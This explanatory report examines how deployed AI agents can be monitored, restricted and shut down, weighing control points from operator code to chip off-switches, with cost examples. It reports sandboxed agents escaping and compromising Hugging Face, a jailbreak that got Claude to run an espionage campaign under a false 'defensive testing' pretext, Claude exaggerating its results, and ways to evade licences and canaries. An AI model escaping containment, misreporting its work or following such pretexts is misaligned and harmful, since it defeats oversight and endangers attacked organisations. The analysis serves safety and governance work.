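# Controlling AI Systems After Deployment: Where It Can Be Enforced, What Monitoring Costs, and How Shutdown Works

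## What is running when an AI system is deployed, and what controlling it means

Post-deployment control of AI covers the technical, organisational and legal means by which people restrict, monitor or stop an AI system that is already in use. Much safety work happens before release, when a company trains its model to decline dangerous requests and tests what it can do. Those tests mostly take place in controlled settings and leave much unknown about how the system will behave in use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI system can behave differently when given the same input twice, and that no test reproduces the variety of real use. They count the post-deployment period from the point when a system is at least partly in operation.

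The hardest cases are agents, meaning AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running code or making payments, with little human involvement. An agent's mistake can move money or delete a file before anyone has seen it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer can do harm only through the person who reads it. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international statement of research priorities, says agents can cause greater harm partly because people have fewer chances to step in.

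### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer service, and a customer writes in the chat window that her parcel never came and she wants a refund. This is an ordinary job for an agent. *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, lists refunds for lost orders among the things a tool might do.

1. The customer's message reaches the shop's program, the ordinary software around the model. The program combines the message with the shop's standing instructions and a list of available tools, say one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund.
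2. The program sends this bundle to a model, the trained network that turns text into more text. The model belongs to an AI company and runs on servers that the company rents from a cloud provider.
3. The model returns a short piece of structured text that names the look-up tool. So far nothing has happened to any order.
4. The program reads that text, searches the shop's database, and sends the model the original message, the model's own first reply and the result of the search.
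5. The model returns a second piece of text, which names the refund tool.
6. The program contacts the payment company and sends along a credential, a password or digital key that lets a program use an account. The payment company's system accepts the key and moves the money.
7. The program passes the confirmation to the model, the model returns a sentence for the customer, and the program displays it. Since this last reply names no tool, the loop ends.

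The model produced text three times and did nothing else. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describes the same arrangement, in which the model returns a structured call and the customer's own code runs it. The program used that text to run a search and then make a payment. Between steps 5 and 6, it could instead have dropped the request, reduced the amount, or held the payment until an employee had looked at it.

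OpenAI's guide advises that if the program already has the order number, the code should supply it, and the refund tool should not take an order number from the model. OpenAI recommends this to make the model's task easier, but it also means the model cannot refund a different customer's order, whatever text it produces, because the code determines which order is refunded.

However, this protection depends on how narrow the tool is. Anthropic also publishes ready-made tools for running shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) and for operating a desktop or a browser. A program that runs any command the model writes still stands between text and action, but it filters little. For web search and some code execution, Anthropic's servers run the tool instead of the customer firm's program, and one request can set off several searches before any response reaches the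 firm. The firm can read what happened afterwards, but it can't intervene before the tool runs.

So the word "agent" covers much more than a model. Singapore's government has published guidance on such systems, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). A law-firm summary on Mondaq, *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, describes the model as the component that reasons and plans, and lists the agent's instructions among the other components. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, also includes credentials, cloud infrastructure and the human users. The credential is important because the payment company received a valid key and could not tell from the key alone whether a model or a shop assistant had drafted the request.

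### Developer, operator and user

The developer ("provider" in EU law) is the organisation that trains a model and usually also serves it. The operator ("deployer" in EU law) is the person or firm that puts an AI system to work, whether or not it built the model. The user is whoever gives the system a request and receives the answer. In the refund case, the developer was an AI company, the operator was a shop and the user was a customer. They may have dealt with one another only through the chat window and a standard contract.

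A single company can also train the model, run the program and employ the user, as when an engineer at an AI developer has a new model write test code. As Singapore AISI notes, developers use their most capable models internally first, and without external oversight. With internal use, the company can change any part of the arrangement without asking anyone, but no outside customer is there to notice a fault.

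An organisation can be responsible for an AI system it did not build. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organisations there remain legally accountable for what their agents do, and the framework applies whether they develop the agents in-house or use a third party's. The cloud provider and the payment company fit none of the three roles, although either could have halted the refund. Where a developer has published a model's weights (its numerical parameters), an operator with enough hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement.

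### Monitoring, oversight, control and shutdown

Writers on AI often use "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably. Rao and colleagues define monitoring to include any kind of measurement, tracking or data collection, and their definition does not require anyone to act on the results. Oversight adds a person or body responsible for judging those results and acting on them.

Engineers use "control" to mean regulating a running system towards a desired outcome, often through feedback. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), defines control as the ability to exercise oversight over a system and to "adjust or halt its behavior" when it acts in unwanted ways.

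Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. They begin with research on company boards, which borrows an older definition of control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and treats oversight as watching what others do without doing it oneself. In their own account, control happens before or during an act, as part of day-to-day operation, while oversight happens after the act, at the level of management and policy, or both. Oversight can correct mistakes, create incentives and teach lessons, but they argue that it prevents harm only through some control. For example, an alarm that flags odd refunds prevents further ones only if a person or a piece of software blocks them.

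Shutdown means ending all or part of a system's operation, temporarily or permanently. It is one of several forms of control, and the older definition calls it "terminate". Its effect depends on what someone switches off, because the shop can halt its own program while the same model keeps serving every other firm that uses it. Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice as well as a technical device, since somebody needs the authority to order it and evidence to justify it.

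How well does Manheim and Homewood's line hold? Three arrangements at the shop put some strain on it.

In the first case, the program writes every refund to a log that nobody reads. Manheim and Homewood list logging among the methods of oversight, but an unread log fails their main condition. They hold that all oversight depends on the ability to detect failures, and that auditing a log helps only if the audit can establish what happened. They also suggest a rough measure of supervision, which multiplies the share of cases covered by the share of faults detected and the share of those faults corrected. An unread log covers every case but detects no faults, so it scores zero. It is better described as monitoring, which is a good reason to keep that term separate from oversight. The log still has some value because an investigator may open it after a complaint. Oversight starts then, provided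 that the log holds enough information. A list of amounts without the customers' messages would not show which refunds were fraudulent.

In the second arrangement, an employee sees each refund as it happens but cannot block it, or has an "approve" button and four seconds to press it. Manheim and Homewood do not accept this as control, even though a person is involved while the process runs. They describe a "veneer" of human oversight in systems that include people to tick a box and were never built to respect their judgment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what reviewers must have: enough information to judge by, enough time to judge it, the authority to intervene, and a way to change what happens next. The employee with no button has no way to change what happens next, and the employee with four seconds has too little time to judge.

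So neither of them controls anything, though the first may still exercise oversight. Her watching is useful if she can report a bad pattern to a manager who will change the rules, or have a wrong payment reversed the next morning, as banks sometimes do with fraud. If she can do neither, employing her costs more than keeping a log and achieves no more. Even authority and time may not be enough. Manheim and Homewood think real-time review of AI-written changes to complex software is not meaningful, because even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will affect.

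The third arrangement is a spending limit. The program blocks any refund above $100 and stops issuing refunds once the day's total reaches $2,000. No reviewer takes part, but this is still control in the full sense, since the limit is set in advance and takes effect before the money moves. Manheim and Homewood compare such limits to the automatic regulation of a fuel injector, which works too fast for any person to supervise. The shop could instead write "never refund more than $100" into the model's instructions. Manheim and Homewood would count that as control too, but it works only as long as the model's output conforms to it, while the program enforces the limit whatever the model produces.

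The spending limit cannot cover a case that its author failed to foresee. Twenty fraudulent refunds of $99 come to $1,980 and pass on the same day. Somebody has to discover that, decide that the limit is wrong and change it. The limit therefore still needs occasional oversight at the level of management, even though no single refund needs a reviewer.

The distinction is therefore useful but not sharp, as Manheim and Homewood acknowledge with the example of a factory that has an automated production line and a human inspector at the end of it. One can describe the production line as a system and the inspector as oversight of it, or describe both as a single system with built-in control. They call the choice a management decision about how to document the arrangement, though one with practical effects. The shop mainly needs to know whether anyone or anything can stop a refund before it takes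 effect, and whether anyone has the job of finding bad refunds.

### What one more check costs

Both tasks cost money, which can be measured as an average or a marginal cost. The average cost of monitoring is the total cost divided by the number of things watched. The marginal cost is the extra cost of watching one more task or worker once monitoring is set up. If the fixed cost is *F* and each check costs *c*, then *n* checks cost *F* + *cn* in total, so the average cost is *F*/*n* + *c* and the marginal cost is *c*.

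In a hypothetical example, the shop might pay $6,000 a month to license and maintain checking software, plus 2 cents for each refund the software examines. It could instead pay a person $30 an hour to check refunds. At three minutes each, that comes to $1.50 per refund, with no fixed cost.

| Refunds a month | Software, average | Software, marginal | Person, average and marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
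| 3,000 | $2.02 | $0.02 | $1.50 |
| 30,000 | $0.22 | $0.02 | $1.50 |

At 3,000 refunds a month, the person is cheaper on average, although checking one more refund is 75 times cheaper with the software. The software becomes cheaper overall at a little over 4,000 refunds a month. A shop should compare total costs when deciding whether to buy the software, but if it already owns the software, it should use the 2-cent cost of another check to decide whether to check one more refund.

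Real costs are less smooth than this. A salaried reviewer costs nothing extra per refund until her day is full, and then the next refund requires a second salary. Software checks also tend to leave some work for people. If the software refers one refund in fifty to the $1.50 reviewer, that adds an average of 3 cents per refund, more than the software's own 2 cents. A comparison of checking costs alone also leaves out the residual loss, which is the harm from faults that remain after monitoring. If the software misses one wrongful $40 refund in every thousand refunds it examines, the shop loses another 4 cents per refund.

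The shop, the AI company, the cloud provider and the payment company each had some power to prevent the refund, and each saw a different part of what happened. Where in such a chain can anyone enforce control, and what does monitoring cost?

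## Where a running system can be restricted or stopped

A point of control is a place in the chain from chip to user where someone can observe, restrict or stop an AI system or the people who run it. The refund agent depends on six of them: access to the hosted model, the shop's program, the payment key, the payment company, the cloud provider and the chips in its servers.

These points are not equally useful, and four tests help to compare them:

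- Dependence: the system cannot run without this point.
- Visibility: the holder can see enough to know what to stop.
- Speed: the holder can act before the harm happens.
- Precision: the action does not hit too many others.

A switch can reliably stop an AI system without being selective. For example, cutting the power to a data centre would certainly stop the refund agent, but it would also stop every other program in the building.

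### Hosted access to the model

Each request that the shop's program sends to the AI company contains the customer's complaint, the shop's instructions and the results of earlier tool calls. The company can decline one request, slow an account down, close the account or withdraw the model altogether. If the company sends nothing back at step 5, the program has no refund to carry out.

Companies also restrict some of what a model can do or limit who can use it. Perez describes how Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. The public form, Claude Fable 5, used filtering software to divert requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The other form, Claude Mythos 5, had some safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. That summer, Z.ai, a Chinese developer known for open-weight models, similarly gave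 only selected security partners access to its new model GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A company that hosts a model can cut off access quickly, but it can't always do so selectively. On June 12, three days after the public release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both forms of the model. According to a press report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could read its users' requests but couldn't sort the users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until July 1.

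Ordinary cases have the same weakness on a smaller scale. The AI company can read a claim from a shop's customer that her parcel never came, but it can't check whether the claim is true. It may also see the shop as a single account. If so, closing that account to stop one fraudster cuts off all the shop's customers.

Some things are outside the company's control. It cannot recall a refund that the payment company has already paid. Hosted access passes the dependence test only while the operator has no substitute. An operator that loses access to one company's model can often connect its program to another's, and anyone else who holds the weights can run the model without the company.

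### The operator's program and the keys it uses

The shop's program offers better visibility, speed and precision than any other point for controlling the refund. It has the customer's message, the order record, the model's text and the payment company's reply. It can block one payment and allow the next, and a limit written in its code takes effect before any money moves.

The main weakness of placing limits in the program that runs an agent is that the program belongs to the operator. A shop can limit its own agent this way, but a dishonest or careless operator can remove the limits, and outsiders usually have no access to the program.

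Containment can fail even when the same company develops and operates the system. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of its own models, with reduced safeguards, inside a sandbox (an enclosed test environment). Perez recounts that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dependence test is easy to misjudge here because an agent that can run operating system commands may be able to start a second program that the first one does not supervise.

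The same agent can also be restricted through its credentials. The payment company that issued the payment key and the shop that lent it to the agent can each cancel it. They can also limit it in advance, for instance by allowing refunds to the card that paid and no other transfers. A service that checks the key on every request will refuse the next request after the key is cancelled. Some services instead exchange the key for a temporary pass and may accept that pass until it expires, so a cancellation can take minutes or hours to take effect.

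The payment company can cut off one agent without affecting the rest of the shop's business if each agent has its own key. If an agent shares a key with the human staff, cancelling that key stops the staff too.

Existing keys usually belong to a user or a device and do not identify the same party across different services, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems*. If the refund agent also sends e-mail, the payment company sees one key and the mail company another, and neither can tell that both belong to the same agent. Cancelling a key also does not stop actions that need no key, such as reading a public website, or prevent the agent from using a second key it has found.

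### Outside services, and how they could tell agents apart

An agent that makes payments, sends messages or changes somebody's records has to use a system that someone else owns. The owner can refuse the request, slow it down or block the account without help from the agent's developer or operator.

Hugging Face did this in July. According to Perez, it detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. An outside service can act quickly and with little information because it can see the harm arriving, but it can only block access to its own systems. Hugging Face had no control over the servers running the agents, and it could not ask the right company to stop them because it did not know whose they were.

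Researchers have proposed agent identifiers to fill this gap. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes a marker on selected outputs, such as purchases, that shows whether an AI agent was involved and possibly which one. The marker could come with an "agent card" containing more information about the agent.

Chan and colleagues develop this idea by attaching an ID to each *instance*, which they define by a user and a history of interaction, so one chat session is roughly one instance. If ten thousand customers write to the shop's agent, there are ten thousand instances of one program and one model. They give each instance its own ID because instances can behave differently due to a user's instructions, an attacker's interference or a malfunction. The payment company could then use the ID to block the one session that had gone wrong and keep serving the shop.

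Each ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and attributes, which are any other details that might help, such as the name of the firm running the system, its safety certificates, or earlier incidents. An aircraft's tail number similarly leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. Attributes could also link instances to each other. If a user has one instance start many others, each writing to a different voter, a link from every copy back to the original would help investigators find them all. Access to this information could vary by reader, so that only the authorities could see a user's identity, for example.

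An ID is useful only if others can check it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in another firm's name, and attaching a genuine ID to the wrong instance. Encrypted connections deal with alteration and digital signatures with forgery, while existing standards for binding a record to a piece of content could tie the ID to its proper instance. Even then, the recipient has to trust whoever wrote the ID. This is a serious limit, because people who run a model on their own computers would write their own IDs and could make them up or leave them out. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments. They suggest that financial services might slow down requests without an ID but still serve them.

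Later proposals extend this scheme. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to the numbers an operating system gives running programs, which let an administrator restrict one program without affecting the others. It also warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to single out particular agents and their users. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's domain, from global ones, which anyone on the internet can refer to. It suggests mapping global identifiers to local ones so that an agent's home organisation can confirm that the agent exists.

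*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to the account running it without general registration. Someone plants a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, in material that the suspect agent will read. The agent's program then sends the canary to the model as part of its input, and the company that serves the model can search for it and find the account. In the paper's tests on real agents, canaries made of particular words gave near-perfect detection when nobody tried to evade them. Canaries that rely on meaning could still be detected after paraphrasing, and filtering them out made the operators' agents worse at the task.

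Something like this might have shortened the four days in July, since the agents were reading material on Hugging Face's systems. It would not help with a model that someone runs privately, because no company could do the search. Blocking and account closure are already routine, while instance-level IDs and canaries are still proposals.

### The cloud provider

Renting out computing power makes cloud companies a natural place to look for control, and Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose four roles for them:

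- As securers, they protect the servers, so that thieves cannot copy a model's weights and attackers cannot take down services that many people rely on.
- As record keepers, they keep high-level records of who used how much computing power.
- As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether certain claims hold, such as a developer's claim that a training run stayed below a legal threshold.
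- As enforcers, they limit or cut off customers who break the rules. They might refuse to run an unlicensed model, or disable a system that spreads like a computer worm.

Much of this relies on records that providers already keep for billing and maintenance, which show what hardware a customer rents, for how long, and how heavily the customer uses it. Heim and colleagues argue that these records are probably enough to identify the type of work, such as training a large model or running one, and how much computing it has used. Providers can't learn more detailed facts, such as what data went into a model, unless they can see the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of a chip, will one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

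*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is the most systematic assessment of these methods. It reviews the literature on 20 mechanisms and rates each on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. Cutting off a customer's access is rated currently deployable because providers do it routinely. Telling AI training apart from other work gets the same rating, but only for cooperative customers. Classifiers have recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Identity checks are rated one step lower. US Executive Order 14110 had required them for foreign customers, but the government revoked the order in January 2025.

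None of this data shows what an agent does. The provider can see that a server is running a model, but not whether the refunds it issues are fraudulent. A cloud provider can suspend an account quickly once somebody complains, but it will rarely discover the problem first. The proposals by Heim and colleagues also concern the largest AI systems and the few customers who build them, so a small shop's agent would fall far below any threshold these researchers have in mind.

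How precisely a provider can stop an agent depends on which customer it suspends. Suppose the AI company and the shop rent servers from the same provider. Suspending the shop stops only the refund agent, but suspending the AI company also stops the agents of every other firm that uses the AI company's servers.

Ansari notes that customers can also move to a provider in a less regulated country, and that hardware on a firm's own premises is entirely outside this form of control. Leading AI developers run their own data centres or have partnerships with the few largest cloud companies, so the provider would sometimes be policing itself or a major partner.

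### The chip

Every AI model needs chips, and very few manufacturers make the most powerful chips. This has led to proposals for a switch inside the chip that would work wherever the chip ends up.

The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would sit throughout the chip, each controlling some simple function that the chip cannot do without. A block works as follows:

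1. It generates a long random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever has the authority to license the chip.
2. The authority signs a licence for that number with a secret digital key.
3. The block checks the signature against a matching public key wired into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its stored usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the function it controls.

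The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers up. The authority stops a chip by withholding new licences. Petrie chose this arrangement because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline or in an unknown place. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

Redundancy makes the design hard to defeat, because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions next to them. The blocks take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

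Licensing could take days or weeks to stop a chip. Lawful users would also run out of licences if communications broke down, so Petrie suggests making licences last long enough to restore contact, for example several days. But the longer a licence lasts, the longer a chip can keep running after the authority decides to stop it. Because the allowance is measured in operations, not hours, an owner who expected to lose the licence could also run the chip at a tenth of its speed and make the remainder last ten times as long, provided that the chip never lost power. Licensing could therefore deny someone the use of thousands of stolen chips over weeks, but it would be too slow to stop an agent in the middle of a payment.

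The switch also does badly on visibility, because a block counts operations without any information about what they compute. The licence issuer would have to learn of a problem from somebody else. Petrie doesn't settle who the issuer should be, but mentions national regulators or a group of countries bound by an agreement. Anyone who stole the issuer's keys could license any number of chips, and destroying the keys would permanently disable the chips. He proposes that several parties hold the keys jointly and keep backups in different places.

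*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a complete shutdown too drastic because it would also disrupt other work on the same system, and proposes slowing the chip down by degrees instead. Another scheme that Ansari describes would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. This scheme resembles a product that Intel already sells for unlocking features of its processors.

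As of April 2026, Ansari rated embedded off-switches as needing research and development, which on his scale means no working prototype exists. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering of this kind, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to spread widely enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Chips already in use would still have no switch. A version in firmware (the software built into a chip) could come sooner, but Petrie considers it more vulnerable to physical attack, because an attacker might need to defeat only one component. Ansari expects the strongest resistance to be political, since many states would not accept chips that a foreign power could turn off.

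### The six points compared

| Point of control and holder | Dependence | Visibility | Speed | Precision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model access (company serving the model) | Strong, unless another model will do | Partial: messages, but not the facts behind them | Fast: takes effect at the next request | Good for one account, poor for a whole model | In use |
| Program (operator) | Strong while the agent stays inside it | Best of the six | Fast if the limit is in code | Good: down to a single action | In use |
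| Credentials (issuer and operator) | Only for actions that need the key | Partial: which key, but not why | Fast, except for temporary passes | Good with one key per agent, poor with a shared key | In use |
| Outside services (each service's owner) | Only for actions on that service | Partial: the request, but not its source | Fast within its own systems | Good only if it can tell agents apart | Blocking in use; agent IDs proposed |
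| Cloud provider | Strong if the system runs nowhere else | Poor: type and amount of computing | Quick to act, slow to find out | One customer at a time, who may serve thousands | Cut-off in use; detailed verification proposed |
| Chip (issuer of licences) | Strong, but only for new chips | Very poor: a count of operations | Slow: hours to days | Poor: all work on the chip stops | Proposed |

No point passes all four tests. The program comes closest, but it is controlled by the party that others may most need to restrict. The cloud provider and the chip's licensing authority would be hard to do without, but they know the least about what an agent is doing.

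In practice, control often requires getting information from someone who can see a problem to someone who can stop it. In July, Hugging Face saw the intrusion while OpenAI had power over the agents, and it took four days to connect the two. The shop, by contrast, can see a bad refund and block it without asking anyone.

### Published weights

Controls on hosted access work only while the model stays on its developer's servers, and a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access, which publication permanently ends. A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training after publication, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. In AISI's tests, the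 open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

Even when a company keeps its own weights private, other developers publish open-weight models that catch up with its models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. At that average lag, a capability that first appeared in a hosted model in January would be available for download in May.

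Epoch AI based this number on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, which is a generous standard. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the other model's, the gap grew to six months, which moves the example from May to July.

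The true gap between open and closed models may well be longer than the estimate. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that closed developers do not always release their best models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* adds that American companies often take months to release a finished model, while Chinese developers use that time to improve theirs. A company that finishes a model in November and releases it in January has had two months of control that the estimate does not include.

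The index also measures general ability, and a particular dangerous skill may spread sooner or later than the average. The most evidence is available for hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model that was nearly seven months old. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it had fewer of the longer attacks. In 2025 it had measured gaps of six to ten months, so closed models' lead seems to have shrunk.

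However, AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the much larger jump that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Axios reported in August that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, beat Fable 5 on one benchmark for finding known security flaws, but a summary dated October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a broader index of hacking ability. The index is the better guide, since a developer can tune a model to a single test.

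Hosted-only control of a given capability currently seems to last about four to seven months from release. This estimate is based on what open developers have done recently, and they could change course. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 in August, but by October Epoch AI was listing it as the top open-weight model for hacking, so the restriction appears to have lasted about two months.

Someone who has a model's weights may also be unable to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports on a study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models. Mozilla put the gap at 4.4 months. But Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the configuration for serving it lists 64 or more AI chips. Most people who download it cannot run it without renting hardware. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model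 that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

The cloud provider may still be able to restrict or stop a system for some months after the developer has lost control of it. That period ends once similarly capable models can run on consumer hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for such hardware match frontier performance within a year or less.

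The reasons to accept the loss of control over an open model include that it can run privately and that no supplier can change it or take it away. By contrast, every customer of Fable 5 lost access on the same day in June. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against the July intrusion, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

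### Copies on private hardware

Suppose the shop downloads an open model and runs it on a server in its back room. The AI company and the cloud provider can no longer stop it, and the chip has no off-switch. The shop still controls its program, and the payment company can still refuse the key without knowing anything about the model. An ordinary business agent therefore remains fairly easy to stop, because its useful results depend on other people's systems.

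Work that needs no outside service is much harder to restrict or stop. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Someone with enough hardware could download the published fixes and do the rest offline. The first outsider with a chance to intervene would be Mozilla, by delivering the fixes sooner, or the owner of a computer under attack.

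Large groups of chips are easier to detect than small ones because they use a great deal of electricity and give off heat. Ansari rates power monitoring and physical inspection as possible today, but power use alone does not distinguish AI from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and inspection takes too much labour to be continuous. These methods are suited to finding a hidden data centre, but one server in a back room would not stand out.

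A stolen copy of a closed model has much the same effect as a published model, except that fewer people have it. Every form of control through hosted access depends on nobody stealing the weights, so the securer's role in the proposal by Heim and colleagues is more important than its name suggests.

### Agents spread over several providers

An operator can also keep an agent running by giving it backup providers. For example, the shop's program might run on two clouds and call models from four companies, switching whenever one fails. Businesses have good reason to do this, since it keeps one supplier's outage from stopping their work. But Perez warns that a stop at one point may then leave the activity running elsewhere.

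The original refund needed a model, a program, a key and the payment company, so a stop at any one of the four was enough. If, for illustration, each holder acts in time with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. If the agent instead has four interchangeable model companies, cutting off its models requires all four to act, and the chance of that is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. With *n* holders who each act independently with probability *p*, the chance of stopping the agent is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ when any one of them is enough and *p*ⁿ when all of them must act.

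A sensible place to stop an agent is at something it has only one of. The refund agent may use four models and two cloud providers, but if every payment goes through one account, the payment company can stop all refunds by closing that account. This also stops refunds by the shop's human staff, unless they have a separate key.

If the agent has spares of everything, several holders need to act, and they first need to recognise that they are dealing with the same agent. Existing tools give them little help, because account names and keys differ from service to service and each cloud provider's records cover only its own customers. Ansari notes that a customer rejected by one provider can split the work among others. A global identifier, or a link from each copy to its original, would make the connection visible, but only if operators attach it honestly. For now, only the operator is likely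 to know every place where the agent runs and every key it uses, provided that it has kept a list.

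## Holding the operators of AI systems to the rules

A shop that uses its refund agent to cheat customers will not help anyone stop the agent, and it controls the program, the keys and the list of backup suppliers. Outsiders can still pressure the people who run the shop by threatening to take away something they want to keep, such as an account, a licence or money. To do so, they need to know who the operator is and be able to show what it did.

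| Means | Who enforces it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The company selling access | Documents or payment details that match a real person or firm |
| Terms of use | The same company, under its contract | Requests and replies that show a forbidden use |
| Account suspension | The same company, without a court | Whatever the company finds convincing |
| Record-keeping duty | A regulator | The records, and some way to notice gaps in them |
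| Audit | An auditor, then whoever can act on the findings | Access to records, staff and the system itself |
| Liability | An injured party or a public lawyer, through a court | Proof of harm and its cause, and usually of fault |
| Penalty | A regulator or a court | Proof that the operator broke a particular rule |

An identity check shows who opened an account, but not who is using it today or for what purpose. Records are less reliable because the operator usually writes them. If a shop's log lists 40 refunds and the payment company's lists 60, an investigator can look into the difference, but only because the payment company kept its own record.

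Twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legally required.

### What account bans did to GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its agent for programming work. It described what it found that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group had aimed at about 30 organisations, among them technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful. The campaign worked roughly like this:

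1. People chose the targets and built a program that connected Claude to ordinary tools for testing network security.
2. They told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests. They also divided the attack into small tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself.
3. Claude surveyed the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them.
4. It collected passwords, used them to get further into the networks, and sorted the stolen data by its likely value.
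5. People approved the main steps, such as the move from surveying a network to attacking it.

Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions per target. There were thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any human team could have worked. A single request to test a password might come from an honest security tester, but the pattern across many requests was much harder to explain as legitimate work, and the company serving the model was well placed to see it.

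Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. The warnings may have done more good than closing the accounts, because a victim that knows about a break-in can change its passwords and shut the intruder out.

The bans could not recover stolen data or cancel stolen passwords. The group kept its program and tools, which it could connect to another company's model or to one with open weights. It could also try to come back under other names. If a company takes *d* days to recognise a returning group, and the group takes *r* days to get a new account, the group has access for a share *d*/(*d* + *r*) of the time. When recognition takes ten days and a new account takes one, the share is 91%. A strict identity check that makes a new account take ten days lowers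 the share to 50%, and so does recognising the group within one day if a new account still takes one. Doing both lowers it to 9%.

An identity check might also have exposed the story about the security firm as false, although a state can supply convincing documents. Written permission from the owner of each network, which honest testers normally have, would have been better evidence.

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. Outside security specialists complained that the company had published none of the technical traces that would let others check its account or search for the same intruder. Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations, but they too rely on AI companies' security analyses. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results and claimed to have passwords that did not work, so its share of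 the work may overstate what it achieved.

### When should a third party answer for the misconduct?

Anthropic acted without a court order, and no fine was likely to reach the group. Cases like this are the usual argument for putting a legal duty on someone who is easier to reach. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, called this gatekeeper liability, meaning liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. He had lawyers and accountants in mind. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the idea to internet companies and quotes Kraakman's four conditions, which come to this:

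1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers themselves.
2. Private parties have too little reason of their own to act as gatekeepers.
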